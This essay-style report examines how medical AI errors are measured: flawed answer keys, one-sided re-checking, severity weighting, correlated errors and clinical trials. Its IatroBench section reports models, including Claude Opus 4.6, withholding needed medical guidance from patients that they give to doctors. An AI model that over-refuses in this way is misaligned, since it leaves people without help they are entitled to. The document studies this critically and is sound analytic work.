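The same three physicians disagreed more about the AI systems' answers. Of 100 answers, Stinard accepted 46, the other senior physician 39 and the resident 65. Half of the answers came from a system Stinard had built, and half from a language model without access to the records. Stinard rated his system 36 points better and the other senior physician rated it 30 points better, but the resident's ratings differed by only 2 points. The resident was the only one of the three with no earlier connection to the project's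 author. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference of up to about 22 points in the resident's ratings. Still, a reader who saw only one physician's ratings could have concluded either that Stinard's system was much better or that the two were about equal.

Reviewers found few errors in the third key. For *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the records of 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. Language models extracted decision rules from textbooks and guidelines, then programs and other models matched the rules to patients. Three residents in obstetrics and gynaecology who had not helped build the test reviewed the same 100 randomly chosen questions, using each patient's record up to the point at which the question was set. By majority vote, they judged 96 answers correct, 1 incorrect and 3 uncertain. The uncertain answers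 include one on which the residents gave three different verdicts.

| Audit | Who wrote the key | Questions audited | Did the physicians see the key first? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Two language models and scripts | All 1,047 by AI, 50 of the most disputed by physicians | No | At least 27% wrong or impossible to calculate |
| Stinard | Language software, with some corrections by physicians | 120 of 400 | Yes | 44% fully correct |
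| Xiang and colleagues | Language models applying textbook rules | 100 of 1,500, at random | Yes | 96% correct |

The residents saw the proposed answer before they judged it, and accepting an answer is easier than working one out, so the true figure may be somewhat below 96%. The sample was random, though, so readers can generalise from it. For one clear error in 100, the 95% confidence interval reaches a little above 5%, so Xiang's estimate that fewer than 5% of the answers are clearly wrong is about right. "Fully correct" was also a stricter standard than "correct", but that can hardly explain the difference between 44% and 96%. Software wrote most of all three keys, so knowing that AI helped to make a key is little help in judging its quality until somebody checks a sample.

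### Re-checking only one side

Once an audit finds errors in the answer key, the developer of an AI system has an obvious reason to recheck the system's answers that were marked wrong, but this recheck can itself go wrong.

An AI system and a physician each assess the same 1,000 cases, and the answer key is wrong on 50. The AI's answers differ from the key in 120 cases and the physician's in 150, so the AI leads by 3 percentage points. The developer's experts re-check the AI's 120 errors and find that in 40 of them the AI was right and the key wrong. They subtract these 40 from the AI's errors and announce a lead of 7 points.

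A full re-check also removes 30 errors from the physician's count. It then adds 10 errors to the AI's count and 15 to the physician's, for wrong answers that had counted as correct because they matched a wrong key. The AI's true total is 120 − 40 + 10 = 90 errors, and the physician's is 150 − 30 + 15 = 135.

| | AI errors | Physician errors | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the original key | 120 | 150 | 3.0 points |
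| After re-checking only the AI's errors | 80 | 150 | 7.0 points |
| After re-checking each side's own errors | 80 | 120 | 4.0 points |
| After correcting the key for both sides | 90 | 135 | 4.5 points |

The one-sided re-check brought the AI's measured error rate closer to the true 9%, moving it from 12% to 8%, but it increased the error in the measured lead from 1.5 points to 2.5. Letting each side appeal the answers it was marked wrong on is much better, but it still makes both error rates look too low, because neither side appeals when its wrong answer was marked correct.

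Re-checking all 1,000 cases may cost too much. The FDA describes a cheaper design for comparing a new test with an existing method. Researchers apply the reference standard to every case where the two disagree and to a random sample of the cases where they agree, then adjust the results for the sampling.

Suppose the AI and the physician both differ from the key in 70 of the invented cases, so at least one of them differs from it in 200. The auditors re-check these 200, find 44 of the 50 wrong keys and apply the corrections to both sides, which gives the AI 84 errors and the physician 129. The true totals are 90 and 135, because in the six cases the auditors missed, the AI and the physician both gave the same wrong answer as the key. The auditors also re-check a random 200 of the 800 undisputed cases, where each wrong key they find represents about four. If they find one, they estimate 88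 errors for the AI and 133 for the physician. If they find two, they estimate 92 and 137.

The AI's lead is 4.5 points in each of these calculations because a mistake that both sides made adds equally to both totals. A hospital that only wants to know which side did better therefore needs to re-check only the cases that either side disputes and apply the corrected key to both. If it also wants to know whether either side meets an error limit, it needs the sample of undisputed cases too.

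### Discrepant analysis in laboratory testing

Laboratories faced this problem long before AI developers did. A new test for an infection is often more sensitive than the old one, so some of its apparent false alarms come from patients who really are infected. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes a widely used technique in which a laboratory runs both tests on every specimen and uses a third test only where the two disagree. This technique is called discrepant analysis.

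*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes the version closest to one-sided re-checking. The laboratory re-tests specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on the old one. If the third test is also positive, the laboratory reclassifies the patient as infected and recalculates the new test's scores. Those scores can only rise or stay the same, because the laboratory never re-tests a specimen on which the first two tests agreed.

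The scores would rise even if the third test were useless. In the invented example, a developer who tossed a coin for each of the AI's 120 errors would count about 60 of them as correct, cutting the error rate from 12% to about 6% with no new information about the patients.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* shows how large the improvement from re-testing can look. The assay detects two kinds of bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one of them, the assay's sensitivity was 91% (10 of 11 specimens) and its specificity 96% (45 of 47). After re-testing of the three specimens on which the two tests disagreed, both figures rose to 100%. The revised table is hard to reconcile with the first. Only those three results were in dispute, but the number of specimens positive on both tests rose by four, and the total number of specimens fell from 58 to 57.

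Re-testing often fails to resolve disagreements between results. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers could not resolve 34 of the 62 discrepant results they investigated. They still reported that agreement on positive results rose to 95.3% after re-testing.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the findings of an investigation into discrepancies but leaves the performance figures unchanged. Readers can see that some apparent errors might not be errors, and the score remains comparable with others from the same method. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

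AI developers could adopt the same practice with little extra work. They would publish the score against the original key, list the answers they dispute, and issue a new score only after applying a corrected key to all the humans and AI systems in the comparison.

### Excusing the experts' mistakes

One-sided re-checking can favour people too. An early example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, scored 65%. After seeing the question writer's answer and explanation, some recognised that they had made a clear mistake. Discounting those mistakes raised the expert score to 74%.

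Models had no such second chance. A model scoring 70% would have been above the experts' first figure but below their second. The best models now score far above both, so the choice of figure no longer changes the winner on GPQA, but it would still matter on a newer test where scores are close.

The 74% is evidence about the key, because an official answer is probably sound if an expert who got the question wrong then accepts it. But the figure is a poor human baseline. An expert who recognises a mistake after seeing the answer still made it, just as a doctor who recognises a missed clot once the scan comes back still missed it. The 65% is the fairer comparison with a model's first answer. Offering models the same second look would not fix the problem, since a model might accept any confident explanation, including a wrong one.

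### Designing a fair audit

A fair audit starts by hiding who gave each answer. In the Boston emergency study, the graders could rarely tell which diagnoses came from the AI system. Writing style can still reveal the source after names are removed. Stinard randomised the labels on the two systems' answers but noted that his own system wrote in a more structured way, so graders might have recognised it. Auditors can reduce this risk by having somebody rewrite all answers in the same format and at a similar length, without changing the recommendations.

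The same judges should also assess both the AI's answers and the doctors'. In Stinard's study, the resident accepted 65 of 100 answers, while the two senior physicians accepted 39 and 46. If the resident had judged only the AI's answers and a senior physician only the doctors', the choice of judges alone would have given the AI an advantage of 19 to 26 percentage points. Each judge should answer the question before seeing the key or anyone else's answer, because it is easy to accept a plausible answer after seeing it.

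Auditors need to settle the rules before they see any results. They have to decide who breaks a tie, whether an ambiguous question counts for both sides or neither, and what counts as a correct answer, which might include a calculated score that is slightly off. They may also want judges to record how serious each error is. Papers often don't report these decisions. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how research papers describe human evaluation of long AI-written texts in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, and found that only about half included the guidelines given to the judges.

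Changing a rule later isn't always self-serving. Stinard replaced his main measure after outside reviewers objected that he had helped judge his own system, and the new measure showed a smaller advantage for that system, 22 points instead of 39.5. Still, he already knew both results when he made the change. Researchers who do this should report both measures and explain the change, as he did.

The audit should also cover answers that nobody disputes. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this when they audited the answer keys for medical exam questions they had used to test language models. They audited 612 questions: 445 on which their four best models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models in the main comparison had missed, and 60 chosen at random from the 1,448 that all twelve had answered correctly.

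They shuffled the groups together and gave the questions to an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5. The auditor saw each question, its answer choices and the key, but not the question's group or any model's answer. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection, and they kept an objection only if this reviewer also rejected the key. They kept 125 of the 136 objections.

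| Questions | Audited | Flagged | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 125 flagged questions, only 25 have an official answer that is wrong or out of date. The others are badly written or have more than one good answer. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and didn't change the models' ranking, except that two tied models were no longer tied.

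This design works well for comparing models with one another, because the same removals apply to all of them. It cannot correct the comparison with people, because nobody can recalculate the old human-expert scores without the experts' answers to individual questions. Comparing the models' higher scores with the old expert scores would repeat the one-sided re-check.

The sample of undisputed questions was also small. None of the 60 had a faulty key, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, or about 70 of the 1,448 questions. And the audit included none of the roughly 1,080 questions outside all three groups.

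### Whether an AI auditor can be impartial

Nananukul and Kejriwal note that AI judges can favour text written by themselves or by similar models. Their audit largely avoided this, because the AI auditor was not given the tested models' answers, and its maker, Anthropic, had no model in the test. But AI models are trained on much of the same text, so an auditor can make the same mistakes as the tested models even without seeing their answers.

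On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer in place of the official one. The audit upheld a flag on 59 of the 94, and on 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models'. Those keys may be wrong, or the reviewer and the models may have made the same mistake; the results fit either explanation. The clean result for the 60 easy questions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an auditor that shares the models' mistakes would accept a wrong key if all twelve models had given the same wrong answer.

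Anyone can confirm the flags that need no medical judgement. For example, one question refers to a picture that is missing from the dataset, and another has a garbled official answer. A physician needs to check the 25 keys that the audit lists as wrong or outdated, but none has done so. Asking three specialists to answer those 25 questions without seeing the key would take little work and would test the flags that matter most.

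A mistake that an auditor shares with one side counts twice in a comparison between AI and people. In the invented example, the AI truly made 90 errors and the physician 135. Suppose an AI auditor shares the AI system's mistake in 10 cases where the answer key is correct and the physician was right. The auditor overturns those keys, which removes 10 errors from the AI and adds 10 to the physician, so the AI's lead grows from 4.5 points to 6.5. A human auditor who shared 10 mistakes with the physician, in cases the AI got right, would instead shrink the lead from 4.5 points to 2.5. Doctors are therefore not automatically neutral auditors, though people tend to treat them that way.

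Running the same AI auditor several times and taking a vote doesn't correct mistakes it makes consistently. Ye and colleagues, who used five runs of one model, acknowledged that it could misread a scoring rule the same way each time. Their new answers matched the physicians' on 37 of 50 hard questions, compared with 10 for the old key, so an AI auditor can greatly improve a bad key and still be wrong too often for its answers to be treated as final.

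A hospital can test whether an AI auditor is impartial. It could start with 50 cases in which a scan or biopsy has confirmed the answer, then replace 25 of the answers with mistakes that AI systems typically make and 25 with mistakes that doctors typically make. An impartial auditor should catch both kinds about equally often. If it caught 22 of the doctors' mistakes but only 14 of the AI's, the hospital should have physicians re-check the cases in which the auditor sided with the AI. The hospital should test human auditors the same way. For disputes that remain, it can look for evidence that depends on neither auditor, such as the patient's later scans. Where none exists, it can publish the comparison under both rulings.

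## Severity and repetition of errors

Even after an audit corrects an error count, an unnecessary blood test and a missed clot each count as one error. The count also can't show whether 100 errors had 100 separate causes or one cause that affected 100 patients.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose two readers assess the same cases. The first makes 100 errors, all mild. The second makes 60, 50 mild and 10 severe. If a mild error counts as 1 and a severe error as 10, the first reader's harm score is 100 and the second's is 50 + (10 × 10) = 150. The second reader makes 40% fewer errors but has a 50% higher harm score.

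| Weight of a severe error | First reader's score | Second reader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 24 | 100 | 290 |

The two tie at a weight of 5. An evaluator can publish this break-even weight and let readers choose their own, as with missed clots and false alarms in the clot test.

More often, researchers choose the weights themselves. The 24 in the table comes from NOHARM, a test of AI medical advice that weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest at which a small change would barely alter the ranking of the models. Switching between neighbouring sets at that level changed the order of roughly one pair of models in 40. This makes the ranking dependable, but it does not show that patients would accept 24 mild errors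 to avoid a severe one.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, instead weight harms by kind, from 0.25 for wrong information to 0.05 for undermining trust in sound evidence. Their categories include needless expense, which NOHARM leaves out. They describe the weights as their own synthesis and recommend a formal survey of clinicians and medical ethicists to check them.

### Real consultations and 4,249 possible actions

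NOHARM's cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details that might identify the patient. Specialists approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history.

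Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions for every case. Physicians merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings, giving 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Should be recommended | Leaving it out (omission) | Severe, moderate, mild |
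| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | Should not be recommended | Recommending it (commission) | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to a lower tier.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 cancelled the next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave her preventive drugs and went ahead with a slower infusion. Wu's group presents Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

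The weights matter a great deal within a case. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, one severe if omitted, one moderate and two mild. Their weights are 24, 8, 1 and 1, which total 34. A model that recommends all but the most important action covers three of the four, but gets only 10/34, or 29%, of the weighted credit.

The 2026 revision of the paper focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The lowest rate was for a clinical tool from AMBOSS, according to the company. For general-purpose models, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report rates from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The cases were questions that a doctor had sent to a specialist, so these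 figures don't show how often the public's own questions get a dangerous answer, although Klaus and MacCarthy treat them as rates for health advice in general.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Part of that share may come from the grading software, which compared each plan with the list of actions and often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without writing it down. Still, the software's grades matched physicians' grades about as closely as physicians' grades matched one another, so it was probably no harsher than a human grader using the same list.

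Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. This is a weak baseline because it resembles giving a patient no advice, but for some patients that is the real alternative.

The comparator also shows how many cases allowed a severe omission. Because doing nothing can only produce omissions, about 37 of the 100 cases must have contained an action that all three physicians considered vital. GPT-5.5, at 8.9%, may therefore have missed a vital action in as many as a quarter of those cases.

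### 101 physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues then tested 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers randomised the arrangement and scored all 606 plans with the software used to grade the models. The main score combined the weighted share of recommended actions that were appropriate with the weighted share of appropriate actions that the physician recommended.

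Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Some never used it, and those who did sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The gap between users and non-users was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions, but physicians chose whether to use the AI, so better physicians or easier cases could explain some of the gap between users and non-users.

Assisted physicians still scored lower than leading models alone, much as in the earlier trials with GPT-4. The chat records show that one reason is that physicians often left out of their plans appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, which means they had thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 had missed.

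This is good evidence that the physicians wasted useful advice. It is weaker evidence that AI gives better care than physicians do, because the test gave generalists questions that other generalists had referred to specialists. The main results also report the physicians' weighted scores but not their rate of severe errors, so they include no human rate to compare with the models' 2.9% to 24.6%.

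### What a rating of potential harm cannot show

In NOHARM, a severe rating means that physicians expected serious harm if somebody followed a model's plan exactly and added nothing to it. No patient received treatment based on these plans, and the number who would be harmed in practice depends on how people act on them.

Suppose a model fails to recommend a vital scan for 10 patients, and a delayed scan harms one patient in four. The expected number of patients harmed is 0.5 if doctors order the scan anyway for eight of the 10, and 2.5 if the patients rely on the model alone. The model would get the same NOHARM score in both situations.

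The ratings also reflect the habits of specialists at academic hospitals. They exclude cost, which matters because a model can avoid omissions by recommending more care. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. NOHARM penalises harmful tests, but a test that is only wasteful often falls in the uncertain range, where it has little effect on the score.

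### Scoring rules that reward saying too little

Many safety tests count only errors of commission. Let *p* be the chance that an answer contains a harmful mistake, *c* the penalty for that mistake, and *m* the penalty for withholding help that the person needed. The expected penalty is *pc* for answering and *m* for refusing, so answering scores better only when *pc* is less than *m*. If the test ignores omissions, *m* is zero, and refusing scores best whenever a mistake is possible, however badly the person needs an answer.

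In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) scored omission from 0 to 4 and commission from 0 to 3 in 60 scenarios that he wrote to make caution conflict with medical need. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and cannot find a doctor to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of this and suggested where to get an emergency prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It did give a schedule when a psychiatrist asked about a similar patient.

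The refusal is easier to defend than its omission score of 2 suggests, because ten days is too short to stop the drug safely, according to Gringras's own reference answer. But the model did help the psychiatrist, so it could have told the patient more.

| Model | Average commission score | Average omission score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
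| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Lower scores are better. Llama 4 and Mistral look equally safe on commission alone, but Llama 4 left out far more of what people needed. GPT-5.2 has the best commission score, but 18 of its 125 scored replies were blank, and a blank reply contains no wrong statements. Nearly all of its blank replies in the main run occurred when it reached the reply length limit. Without the blank replies, its omission score falls to 0.64, the lowest of the six.

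These omission scores depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them, including those for its own replies. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found no omission harm in 87% of the replies in which Claude had found some. Gringras attributes the disagreement to Gemini's scoring instructions, which cap the omission harm score at 1 for a refusal that directs the person to usable help. Two physicians who followed those instructions agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other.

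Both judges found that the models as a group withheld more from patients than from doctors, by 0.38 points according to Claude and 0.22 according to Gemini. For Claude's replies, the gap was 0.65 points when Claude scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did. The general pattern is therefore better supported than any claim about Claude in particular. Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered excessive caution in at least four models during pilot tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary medical questions.

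### One blind spot and 100 patients

Suppose 100 patients have the same disease with the same rare presentation, such as a clot that causes only shoulder pain. If each sees a different clinician, and each clinician independently has a 10% chance of missing the disease, about 10 patients will get the wrong diagnosis. The number will be between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time.

Now suppose all 100 patients rely on one model, which has a 10% chance of missing this presentation every time and a 90% chance of never missing it. The expected number of misses is still 0.10 × 100 = 10, but the actual number is either 0 or 100.

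Most real cases fall between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two misses, the typical deviation (one standard deviation) from the expected 10 is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99*ρ*)).

| Correlation between misses | Expected misses | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 28 |
| 1 (all or none) | 10 | 30 |

The middle rows use figures from NOHARM, where results on different variants of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. A model that gave bad advice on one variant would usually give bad advice on the others too. The table is a rough guide because these correlations cover results in general, not only missed diagnoses, but it suggests that real models are closer to "all or none" than to independence.

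An auditor who suspects such a blind spot can usually confirm it or rule it out with a few test records, whereas testing a few clinicians reveals little about the rest. An unsuspected blind spot is harder to find. If the presentation occurs in one patient in 1,000, a random test of 200 records has only an 18% chance of including it. A model could therefore pass with a very low error rate and then fail every such patient at the hospital. This possibility is one argument for a stricter limit on AI, though the argument's strength depends on how independent clinicians' errors are.

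### How far models and clinicians share errors

Using several models reduces the danger only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option general-knowledge questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key or from wrong options that would tempt anybody.

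*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it appears, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no blind spots.

In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems diagnosed 150 primary care cases, and all five ranked a wrong diagnosis first in eight of the cases. Even if each system had been wrong 40% of the time, unrelated errors would have produced only one or two such cases. But in seven of the eight, every physician response was also wrong. Those seven cases were probably hard for everyone or had a doubtful official diagnosis, so only the eighth suggests a weakness specific to AI.

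Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. The best model's list of five diagnoses omitted the right one in 34% of cases, and the average physician's list omitted it in 49%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. The actual figure works out at about 24%, so their errors were related, but physicians still named the right disease in 30% of the cases that this model missed. When both were wrong, two models gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones make fewer errors for physicians to catch.

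Clinicians also share errors. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist found 63.9% of cancers on average, and adding a second radiologist raised this to 68.6%. If their misses had been independent, two radiologists would have found 1 − 0.361² = 87%. The result implies a correlation of about 0.8 between their misses, which is in the upper part of the range for NOHARM's models. Some of these cancers were probably almost invisible on the images, and the two radiologists settled disagreements by discussion, which can discard a correct finding. Even so, the assumption in the 100-patient example that clinicians err independently is clearly an idealisation.

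*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two dermatologists with two older AI models on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy results. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than expected by chance, and the dermatologists more so than the models. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin, but 1.5 points less often than expected on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin colour. With only two of each, the study can't show whether dermatologists in general share more errors than models do, or how much of the overlap comes from similar training.

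Before adopting a model, a hospital can measure how often the model and its own clinicians are wrong on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.7% of cases, less than half the 1.5% in the example. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for a model it was about to use.

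The overlap can also grow when the clinician and the model work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should record both answers before either the clinician or the model sees the other's.

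## Measuring AI errors in patient care

A trial in real care also captures what doctors do with an AI system's answers, such as dismissing a correct warning. A test on stored cases can't capture this because nobody acts on the answers. If researchers randomly assign which patients or clinicians get the system, the two groups should start out much alike. A later difference in patients' health that is too large for chance then probably comes from the system and how people used it.

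The drawback is that researchers have no answer key when the trial begins. They have to wait for errors to become apparent and look for them the same way in both groups.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

A Swedish trial of breast screening had an unusually good way of finding errors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned half to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot possible cancers.

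The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Counting them serves as an error audit because many missed tumours grow until they cause a lump or another symptom, whether or not an AI system helped read the mammogram. Nobody has to choose which readings to re-check, so both groups get the same audit. The audit also covers mammograms that the AI system and the radiologists both judged clear, which a review of disagreements would leave out.

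Some interval cancers could not have been seen on the earlier mammogram, so they are not reading errors. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and classify each as a missed cancer, minimal signs, or clear. Random assignment removes most of this problem when comparing two groups, because cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both.

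The detection rates below come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

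Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers in their non-inferiority margin, so the AI service narrowly passed. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which would be a good reason to adopt it even if it missed as many cancers as before.

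The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% (73.8% before rounding)

Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, but the totals were 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without it. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Some might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers and not from cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is reassuring because confined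 cancers are more often harmless. The next screening round would be a better guide, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI really found them earlier.

The trial compared two ways of running a screening service, so it can't show how many cancers the AI system would miss by itself. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study in the same review, came closer to testing that. It found that the AI system alone would have detected about 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more.

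### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Primary care lacks the single main question and fairly clear outcome that screening has, as a trial in Kenya shows. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients there. The tool reads an officer's notes during the consultation and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

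The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, because an officer who learned something from the tool would apply it to later patients too. Fifty-two officers had the tool and 51 did not. Together they saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The study audited both groups equally. Research assistants phoned every patient on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group the officer was in. Two family physicians, also unaware of the group, then judged each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve.

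Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. A clinic with sicker patients could therefore raise one group's failure rate more than the other's. The adjusted figure is better, but neither figure shows a clear effect.

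The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Few tools could be expected to halve treatment failure, since much of it has nothing to do with the officer's decisions. On the same assumptions, the trial would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, and detecting it reliably would take around 32,000 patients. For hospital admissions and deaths, the estimate was more than 100,000. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 admissions and deaths to the tool, which is somewhat reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

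Written records did improve. The expert panel rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes in 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating on each were about 70% higher with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a good plan in the record may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* uses the trial as an example of a wider problem, which is that hospitals have often improved something they could measure, such as record-keeping, without improving patients' health.

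Fourteen days is a short time to find errors. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If she had missed it, the child might have seemed well for another two weeks, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success.

### Auditing a system after launch

A hospital may use the system for years after the trial ends, and staff need more than its answers to audit it. For the clot model, they should log the model's version, the patient record it read, its answer, what the doctor did next and what a later scan showed. Without a record of the doctor's decision, they can't tell whether the model missed the clot or the doctor ignored a correct warning.

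Regulators rely heavily on incident reports. The FDA gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Since June 2025, Great Britain has allowed 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. It also requires manufacturers to have a plan for collecting data on their devices in use and to report a significant rise in less serious incidents. The FDA can order a recall, although manufacturers begin most recalls themselves.

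Like malpractice claims, these reports can't be used to calculate an error rate. If the model and the doctor both miss a clot, the patient's family may never learn that software was involved. The hospital therefore also needs to check a random sample of ordinary cases, including those where the model found nothing.

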